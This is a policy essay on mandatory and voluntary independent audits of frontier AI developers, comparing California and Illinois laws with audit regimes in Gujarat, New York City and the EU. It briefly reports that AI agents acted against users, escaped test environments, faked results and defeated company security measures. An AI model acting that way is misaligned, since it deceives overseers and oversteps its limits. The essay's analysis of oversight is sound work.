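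The limits on the investigation's subject mattered more to anyone who wanted an audit. OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the company's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could explain what the agents did and how they worked together. They did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its published safety framework when it built and supervised the test, which is where a compliance auditor would have started.

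According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host outside evaluators permanently. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator might notice a skipped pathogen test before a model's release, whereas an annual auditor might find it a year later. But a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation, and the evaluator's independence would also depend on being free to choose what to examine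 and to publish findings without the company's permission.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 could have made such terms easier to compare. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to disclose how much access outside assessors had before a model's release, whether the assessors were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public or the government. The draft also barred contracts that stopped assessors from reporting catastrophic risks to the Attorney General. The enacted law requires developers only to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

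### Whether to wait for more auditors

People who want to delay mandatory audits can argue that a bad audit may be worse than none. If a law forced ten developers to hire auditors before anyone had agreed on methods, inexperienced firms might produce long reports based on very little checking, and the public would have trouble telling these from good ones. Companies that had paid to meet a poor standard might also resist a better one. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, warn that the number of auditors must not grow at the expense of quality.

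Early auditors would also have been in a weak position if only one or two organisations could do the work. A developer that disliked a finding could have refused to share more than the law required. If METR had been the only qualified auditor, a dispute with one company might have affected its research access at other companies. Waiting a few years could give the state time to approve several competitors and write rules for settling such disputes.

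The argument for mandating audits is that the market may not grow otherwise, because a firm has little reason to train AI auditors if potential clients can refuse to hire any. Most of the money so far has come from people who want audits to exist rather than from companies buying them. AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026 and was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff, The Decoder reported. Some donations came from employees of leading AI companies.

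Voluntary access improved quickly. Within about seven months, METR went from reviewing one Anthropic report to publishing a study of four developers, none of which could veto it. Some capacity can therefore develop without a legal duty, but access can also stop. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

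Governments and customers could create demand for audits in other ways. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits in government contracts and encouraging insurers to offer audited companies better terms. In Europe, a code of practice already calls on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). These measures would help assessors gain experience, but a company that didn't need the contract or the insurance could still refuse an audit.

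A legislature could begin with compliance audits before the market is ready for a full mandate. It could require auditors to publish their methods, how many records they checked and what the developer refused to show them. Financial auditors already follow standards for qualifying their opinion when a client withholds evidence. After two or three years, the state would know much more about whether auditors could also judge the protocols themselves.

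By the estimates above, California needed a few dozen people to check a handful of companies, so starting in 2027 or 2028 would have been ambitious but possible. The committee's caution was understandable in July 2025, when it had less evidence, because METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report and the later work at OpenAI were still to come. A shortage of people is now a weak reason to wait until 2030 for audits of companies' written promises. It is still a better reason to delay requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe.

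## What mandatory audits in other fields have shown

Under both SB 1047 and the 2030 clause, the developer would have hired its own auditor. An auditor hired this way has a reason to be lenient, because a client that dislikes her report can hire someone else next year. She may also be tempted to do less work, because if clients mainly want a clean report, a firm that checks very little can charge less and win the business. The arrangement is close to universal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

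In financial auditing, American lawmakers have limited this conflict of interest but not removed it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. SB 1047 left any such limits to later state rules.

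### Factories in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. In the part of the scheme that Duflo and colleagues studied, a factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

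The written rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could withdraw certification from those that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors were often skipping measurements and presumably inventing the results.

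Working with the regulator, they tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, of which they randomly placed 233 under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an audit firm to each factory at random.
- They paid the firm from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
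- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

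| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with back-checks (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not chosen them, so better firms joining the scheme do not explain the improvement.

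Factories also polluted less under the new system. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator often threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities when they exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely made such threats over small violations, so factories apparently cleaned up where an honest report would have brought the harshest penalties.

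The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

These results suggest a risk in letting developers choose their own auditors, as both California proposals did. Many reports in Gujarat were false even though the state certified auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, which neither bill's text did. California could have charged each developer a fee and assigned the auditor itself. It could also have paid a second auditor to recheck a sample of the first one's work, such as the grading forms for the pathogen tests.

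Such a recheck would work for the promises in a developer's protocol but much less well for safety, so it would have suited the 2030 clause, which covered only those promises, better than SB 1047. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. No agreed instrument exists for measuring an AI model's risk, so the state could not pay auditors for how accurately they judged reasonable care.

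Random assignment would also make less difference in a market with five or ten developers and perhaps three capable audit firms. Each new auditor might need months to understand the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work. They also think that auditors in a concentrated market may care more about their reputations, but doubt that this is enough without oversight.

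An audit in Gujarat cost less than $500, and the auditor might not have taken the measurements, so the rate of false reports there is a poor guide to how often a million-dollar audit of a famous company would be false. Paying auditors centrally would not remove every source of pressure either, since even METR, which took no fee, wanted to stay on good terms with the companies it studied.

An honest report also needs consequences, and under SB 1047 an accurate list of violations might often have brought no fine.

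### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated tools they use in hiring and promotion, and to tell applicants about the tools. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. Employers have had to comply since July 2023.

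The audits rely on a fairly simple measure called the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. Auditors can calculate this from hiring records, so they have a more settled measure than auditors of catastrophic risk would have.

The harder problem is deciding which employers need an audit. According to the vendor guide *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the law covers a tool only if its output "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50. The employer may argue that the recruiter makes the decision and the ranking is only a convenience. An employer that concludes the law does not apply publishes no audit.

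An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no software, uses software that Local Law 144 doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. The title of Lucas Wright and colleagues' 2024 study of the law, *Null Compliance*, describes this situation well. Counting published audits gives the minimum number of employers that obtained one, but not the number that were required to.

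The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had the same difficulty. New York's state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to a summary from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

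RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. The violations were only possible ones, and 32 companies are a small share of the city's employers, but the gap suggests the department had not looked very hard. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

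Published audits can also be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some historical data, such as certain periods, if it discloses the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino studied audits done under the law and reported problems with data reliability, the choice of metrics and the inclusion of demographic groups. They work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits, but the problems they reported are consistent with such loose rules.

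SB 1047's definition of a covered model left developers less room for this kind of argument because it depended on computing power and cost, which can be measured, whereas "substantially assists" is a matter of judgment. Few developers would have been covered, so the Attorney General could also have listed the likely ones and asked any that sent no report to explain. The same is true of the 2030 clause.

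Some of New York's problem would have remained. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a company used, so a developer that was just below the threshold or had fine-tuned a covered model could have stayed quiet. Someone in the Attorney General's office would also have had to read the reports critically. SB 53's incident reporting is closer to Local Law 144 than either audit clause was, because it also relies on companies to decide whether the duty applies to them.

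### Online platforms in Europe

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor assesses compliance with the act and must recommend improvements unless the audit opinion is positive, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The European Commission has set rules for the audits, but each service must verify that its auditor is capable and independent, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains.

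The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did most of the early audits. Nineteen services published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 16 of them (84 percent) received a negative overall opinion. Compact's *From regulation to reality* puts the number at 18, counting both adverse opinions and qualified ones, in which the auditor is satisfied apart from stated exceptions. The higher count may include reports with some negative findings but no negative overall opinion, since Gjorgjiev (2026) says that only Wikipedia's report had no negative conclusions.

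KPMG found 23 reports in the second round, in late 2025. Nineteen services received negative overall opinions, Stripchat received a positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was still investigating them on many points. Temu and XNXX had published no report by December.

These results are much harsher than the old Gujarat reports, although companies chose their auditors in both places. The European reports are public, and the Commission may contradict an auditor who is too generous. The overall opinions also make compliance look worse than it was, because a negative one may rest on a few failures among dozens of duties. Auditors gave negative opinions on 11 percent of individual duties in the first round and 6 percent in the second.

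Opinions varied greatly with the type of duty. These are KPMG's figures for four duties in the second round:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Notify people promptly of decisions on content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
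| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can check whether a service has a contact point by looking for it, and whether a notification was late by comparing two dates. The act leaves much more to judgment on "systemic risks", which are broad harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. Auditors rarely failed a service on its systemic-risk duties and often approved it with comments. KPMG attributes the comments to the broad and subjective interpretation of the articles that set out these duties. KPMG audits some of the services, so it has an interest in presenting the system as workable, but its explanation is consistent with the audit results.

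Critics have found audits inconsistent even on narrower duties. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms were audited on the duty to let influencers label their advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but found all eight platforms compliant.

X's change of auditor raised the familiar worry that auditors try to please their clients. In the first round, FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions in several areas, including its management of systemic risk, which the Commission was already investigating. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), this broke with a norm that the big accounting firms were trying to establish. X hired BDO for the second round. KPMG's analysis shows that BDO gave no negative opinion on any individual duty, though BDO's overall opinion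 was negative because of the Commission's investigations.

That would be expected if X had shopped for a gentler auditor, but X may also have improved or had other reasons for the change. Pornhub's experience suggests otherwise. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in the third round, for the second year running. FTI also disagreed with AliExpress, which rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace "very low", and found that the company had not shown its measures against illegal and suspected counterfeit products to be effective enough.

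Some of the third round's reports had not yet appeared when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December 2026. In many of the published reports, auditors declined to judge matters under official investigation, arguing that the authorities had information the auditors could not see. KPMG did so for TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency duties and its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the marketplace Shein. Several companies had also changed how they score risks, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

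Neither California proposal addressed what an auditor should do during an investigation. If SB 1047 had been in force in 2026, OpenAI's auditor might have declined to assess the company's controls on testing because the Attorney General was investigating those controls. The public would then have had no audit opinion on the subject it cared about most. A legislature could prevent this by requiring auditors to report what they found in the records, even if they leave the legal conclusion to the state.

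Judging by the European figures, auditors might have approved most developers with comments under SB 1047's duty of "reasonable care", which resembles the duties on systemic risk. Checking whether a developer had kept its own promises, as the 2030 clause required, is closer to checking the dates on notifications, and auditors have been willing to fail companies on that.

The speed of the first round weakens the case for waiting until 2030. The first 19 services came under the audit duty in 2023 and published reports by the end of 2024, about a year later, while the Assembly committee wanted to give a handful of companies four years. But the accounting firms could use their existing skills to sample from huge numbers of routine decisions about posts and complaints. An auditor of a frontier developer has fewer, more technical records to examine.

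European auditors also work alongside an active regulator. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the act, 15 of which had led to investigations, and had fined X €120 million. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. SB 1047 would have given California nothing comparable, so auditors there might have had less reason to fear that someone would expose a lenient report.

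OpenAI will soon have to hire an auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The extra duties are due to begin four months after the Commission notified the company. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the audits will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor will have to assess whether OpenAI meets its duties under the DSA, but not whether it followed the frontier AI framework it publishes in California.

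## Auditor registration in California and the audit duty in Illinois

California's legislature passed two laws on AI auditors a year after it removed the audit clause from SB 53. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their work. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state recognise some auditors as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although CBS News headlined its report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois's SB 315 does, requiring annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

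### Which audits AB 1405 covers

AB 1405 was already before the Senate when the Assembly committee added the 2030 audit clause to SB 53. An earlier version of AB 1405, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), applied only to audits that another state statute required. In July 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) noted that no such statute existed yet, although several pending bills would have created one. The SB 53 clause would have done so too, but the legislature deleted it. Without that clause, AB 1405 as then written would not have applied to anyone auditing a frontier developer's safety plan.

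The final text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" more widely, as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law", whether or not any law requires the audit. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A firm that checks whether a developer asked the 200 pathogen questions it promised in its framework would therefore be conducting a covered audit, even if the developer hired it voluntarily. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

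It is less clear whether METR would have to register to review a developer's risk report. METR mostly judges whether the developer's argument about danger is sound, rather than checking the developer's controls. But its study of how four companies monitor their own AI agents came closer to checking controls, because SB 53 frameworks must cover the risks of internal use. A cautious assessor would probably register.

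AB 1405 contains no fine for auditors who don't register. Its complaint and removal procedures apply only to registered auditors, so the state would have to pursue unregistered ones under a different law, such as the Unfair Competition Law.

### The rules for registered auditors

To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws under which it works, and a description of up to 500 words. It must also submit a procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The Government Operations Agency will publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

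Registration is much weaker than a licence, because a firm does not have to pass an examination and could register without ever having worked with a frontier model. The law instead makes each firm responsible for assigning a team with the necessary skills. A firm that had to judge how a model's answers about pathogens were graded, for example, would need a biologist.

After a covered audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report that describes the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them. The report must also state whether the client followed its own safety protocols, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and identify any important gaps in the auditor's access, such as a developer's refusal to share grading sheets. SB 1047 did not require auditors to disclose gaps in their access.

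AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. SB 1047 would have made the developer publish a redacted copy, and even the 2030 clause would have required that the Attorney General receive a summary. Under AB 1405, a developer could receive a damning report and keep it private. The auditor must keep records for ten years, which would help an investigator who already knew about the audit.

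The independence rules changed considerably before the bill passed.

| | Earlier text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only while the person is working on the audit |
| Having recently worked for the client | Auditor could not audit a company that had employed it in the past 12 months | Firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the client in the past 12 months |
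| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |
| Other ties to the client | No financial interest apart from the fee | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence |
| False reports | Explicit ban on knowing misrepresentation | No separate ban, but auditors must be impartial and sign a statement that they followed the law |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |

An individual auditor may now begin negotiating for a job with the developer as soon as they finish the report. But the ban on auditing one's own work closes a gap in SB 1047, under which a firm could have helped design a developer's safety procedures and then audited them. AB 1405 does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, but the agency could add a limit because the law lets it adopt further standards of independence.

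The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and as meeting its reporting rules if their reports also cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must refer the matter to the California Board of Accountancy. These provisions should make it easy for the large accounting firms, which already audit online platforms in Europe, to enter the market.

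### Complaints and employees who speak up

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. Removal would be a serious penalty for a firm that depends on this work, but the law does not require the agency to investigate any complaint or to inspect audits that nobody has complained about. In Gujarat, unannounced rechecks of a sample of readings helped keep auditors honest. AB 1405 has no equivalent.

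An audit firm may not punish an employee for telling the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that the firm is breaking AB 1405. For example, a junior auditor could report that her firm certified 50 grading forms after looking at two. But if she discovers that the developer skipped its pathogen tests, neither AB 1405 nor SB 53's main whistleblower protection covers her for reporting the developer, so she would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

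### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 concerns auditors who can judge risk as well as compliance. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO must demonstrate expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing assessment methods. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an organization. IVO status is optional, unlike registration under AB 1405, which is mandatory for covered audits.

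The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company, but the fee must not depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an IVO may still want to please the company in the hope of being hired again. The agency must also plan for lapses in cybersecurity, which is sensible because an assessor may hold details of unreleased models.

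Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and changes to its governance. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so legislators may not learn, for example, whether a model failed the IVO's tests for help with pathogens.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version that would have created a state commission on AI standards. By June, the commission was to have seven members and write two kinds of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). "Minimum compliance" standards would have covered what state law requires, and "advanced safety" standards would have described systems that went well beyond those requirements.

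Instead of creating a commission, the final law requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This process will produce criteria for choosing assessors. The criteria will probably not specify how many useful answers about pathogens are too many, so the problem that "reasonable care" posed under SB 1047 remains.

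### From liability shield to evidence

An early version of SB 813, before the Senate in 2025, offered developers a rebuttable presumption against liability if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified their model. A court would have assumed that the developer was not liable for harm the model caused unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. People injured because a certifier was careless would still have had to overcome the presumption.

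The enacted law drops the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone audited it under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

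It could also hurt the company. If the auditor had warned that only one biologist was grading the answers, and the developer ignored the warning, the plaintiff would want the jury to read the report. Company lawyers might then advise against commissioning an audit, since a developer without one has no written warning to explain. The clause also depends on the agency identifying suitable standards, and the legislature removed the body that was supposed to write them. The clause gives developers much less incentive to hire auditors than the original shield did.

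### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of AB 1405 wanted to regulate AI auditing before the legislature created demand for it. Oakland Privacy told the Senate committee that new markets attract people to fill them, but the state could reasonably help. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had recommended that the government work on certifying AI auditors.

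The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, all of which had opposed SB 53. TechNet and its allies argued that existing law already protected auditors' employees and that extra rules would confuse them. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, complained that AI auditing lacked common standards, sufficient resources and a framework for governing auditors' professional conduct. The last complaint is an odd reason to oppose AB 1405, which was meant to supply such a framework. The alliance's deeper worry was that the legislature would go on to require audits of private companies, and it preferred to let companies assess their own systems.

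The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) replies that New York City's law on hiring software had already led to the creation of several AI audit firms. That is good evidence that requiring audits creates firms to do them, though these firms mostly calculate selection rates and would need different skills to audit a frontier developer.

Cost was another difficulty. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which an accounting firm could afford more easily than a nonprofit. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of the scheme but does not prevent the state from subsidising it.

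Fathom, an outside organisation, sponsored SB 813, and AI safety groups supported it. Technology trade associations opposed at least the June version, but the Senate approved the final text 37 to 0.

Anthropic had also moved towards supporting outside assessment. In 2024 the company expected the law to require some form of third-party testing eventually, but thought it was still "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective". In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Dario Amodei wrote that the dangers were now clear and that it was time to go beyond transparency. He compared frontier models to aircraft, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards.

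Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would receive an unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely. This goes further than either California audit clause on access and publication, but the evaluator would mainly judge the developer's account of its risks rather than check whether staff had followed each step of a protocol. Anthropic had worried in 2024 that the state might control auditors through vague standards, and its new proposal relies more on the evaluator's own published judgment.

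### What California requires of frontier developers

SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require developers to use them. In July 2026, the Assembly committee wrote that the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

That changed in September, but only for companion chatbots. SB 1119 requires their operators to undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A frontier developer that runs such a chatbot may need one, but the auditor would not have to examine the company's plan for managing the risk of biological weapons or cyberattacks.

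Newsom soon asked whether the state should go further. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites agents that defeated companies' security measures and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order brings forward work on both new laws.

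| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Auditors must register before doing covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will be in office for all of these dates. That governor could revise the order, but the deadlines in the laws would remain.

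The order also told state agencies to study two forms of mandatory outside checking. One would place an IVO inside each large frontier developer to conduct regular audits. The other would have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 already requires, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The second could restore much of the 2030 clause, depending on how the legislature wrote it, because a verifier would have to compare what a company published with what it did.

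Four outside experts advised on the study, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute (*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026)). The order gave the agencies until 16 November to submit their recommendations, but only the legislature can make them legal requirements.

### Illinois and New York

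The Illinois audits are due to begin two years later than SB 1047's would have and two years earlier than those in SB 53's deleted clause. Illinois therefore gives auditors some time to prepare, but only half as long as the California committee in 2025 thought they needed.

The two states' rules are likely to cover much the same few developers, most of them based in California. AB 1405 refers only to "state law", which most naturally means California law, because auditors must list the California laws they work under. A firm that checked only a developer's compliance with its Illinois duties would therefore probably not need to register in California. If it also checked compliance with SB 53, it would have to register from 2029.

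A developer that must already pay for an Illinois audit might well ask for both audits at once, because the auditor would need many of the same records. California's frontier developers could then be audited without the state requiring it, but AB 1405 would not entitle the state to a copy of the report.

New York is a weaker precedent for independent audits than the Assembly committee suggested in July 2025, when it said that the RAISE Act required them. An early version of the bill required an annual third-party audit, but the legislature appears to have removed that requirement before both houses passed the bill that June, so the committee was probably describing an outdated version. The law that New York eventually enacted resembles SB 53 in requiring published frameworks and incident reports, and it does not appear to require audits.

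### The White House accord and federal preemption

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that Trump described as a way for the industry to "self-police" (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). They include all five that the San Francisco Public Press counted as subject to SB 53's main duties. The accord calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

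All five companies have accepted the idea of an outside auditor, which makes it harder for them to argue that nobody can do the work. But a company that never appoints one breaks no law. The accord could gain some legal force indirectly in California. A developer that announced that an external auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk, when no audit had taken place, would probably violate SB 53's ban on false statements, though it could avoid that risk by not making any statement about an audit.

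The White House's 2026 policy framework also calls for a single national standard that would override, or preempt, "burdensome" state AI laws, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but neither a policy framework nor a voluntary accord can do so by itself. MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that federal legislation remained stalled, and expected other states to follow California's audit laws the next year.

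Newsom and the major AI companies also want national rules, but Newsom has said that California's policy should be the "national baseline". A federal law that set minimum requirements would let California and Illinois require more, while one that set a maximum could override both SB 53's framework duty and the Illinois audit duty. California's auditors would then have fewer state duties to check, unless Congress created an audit requirement.
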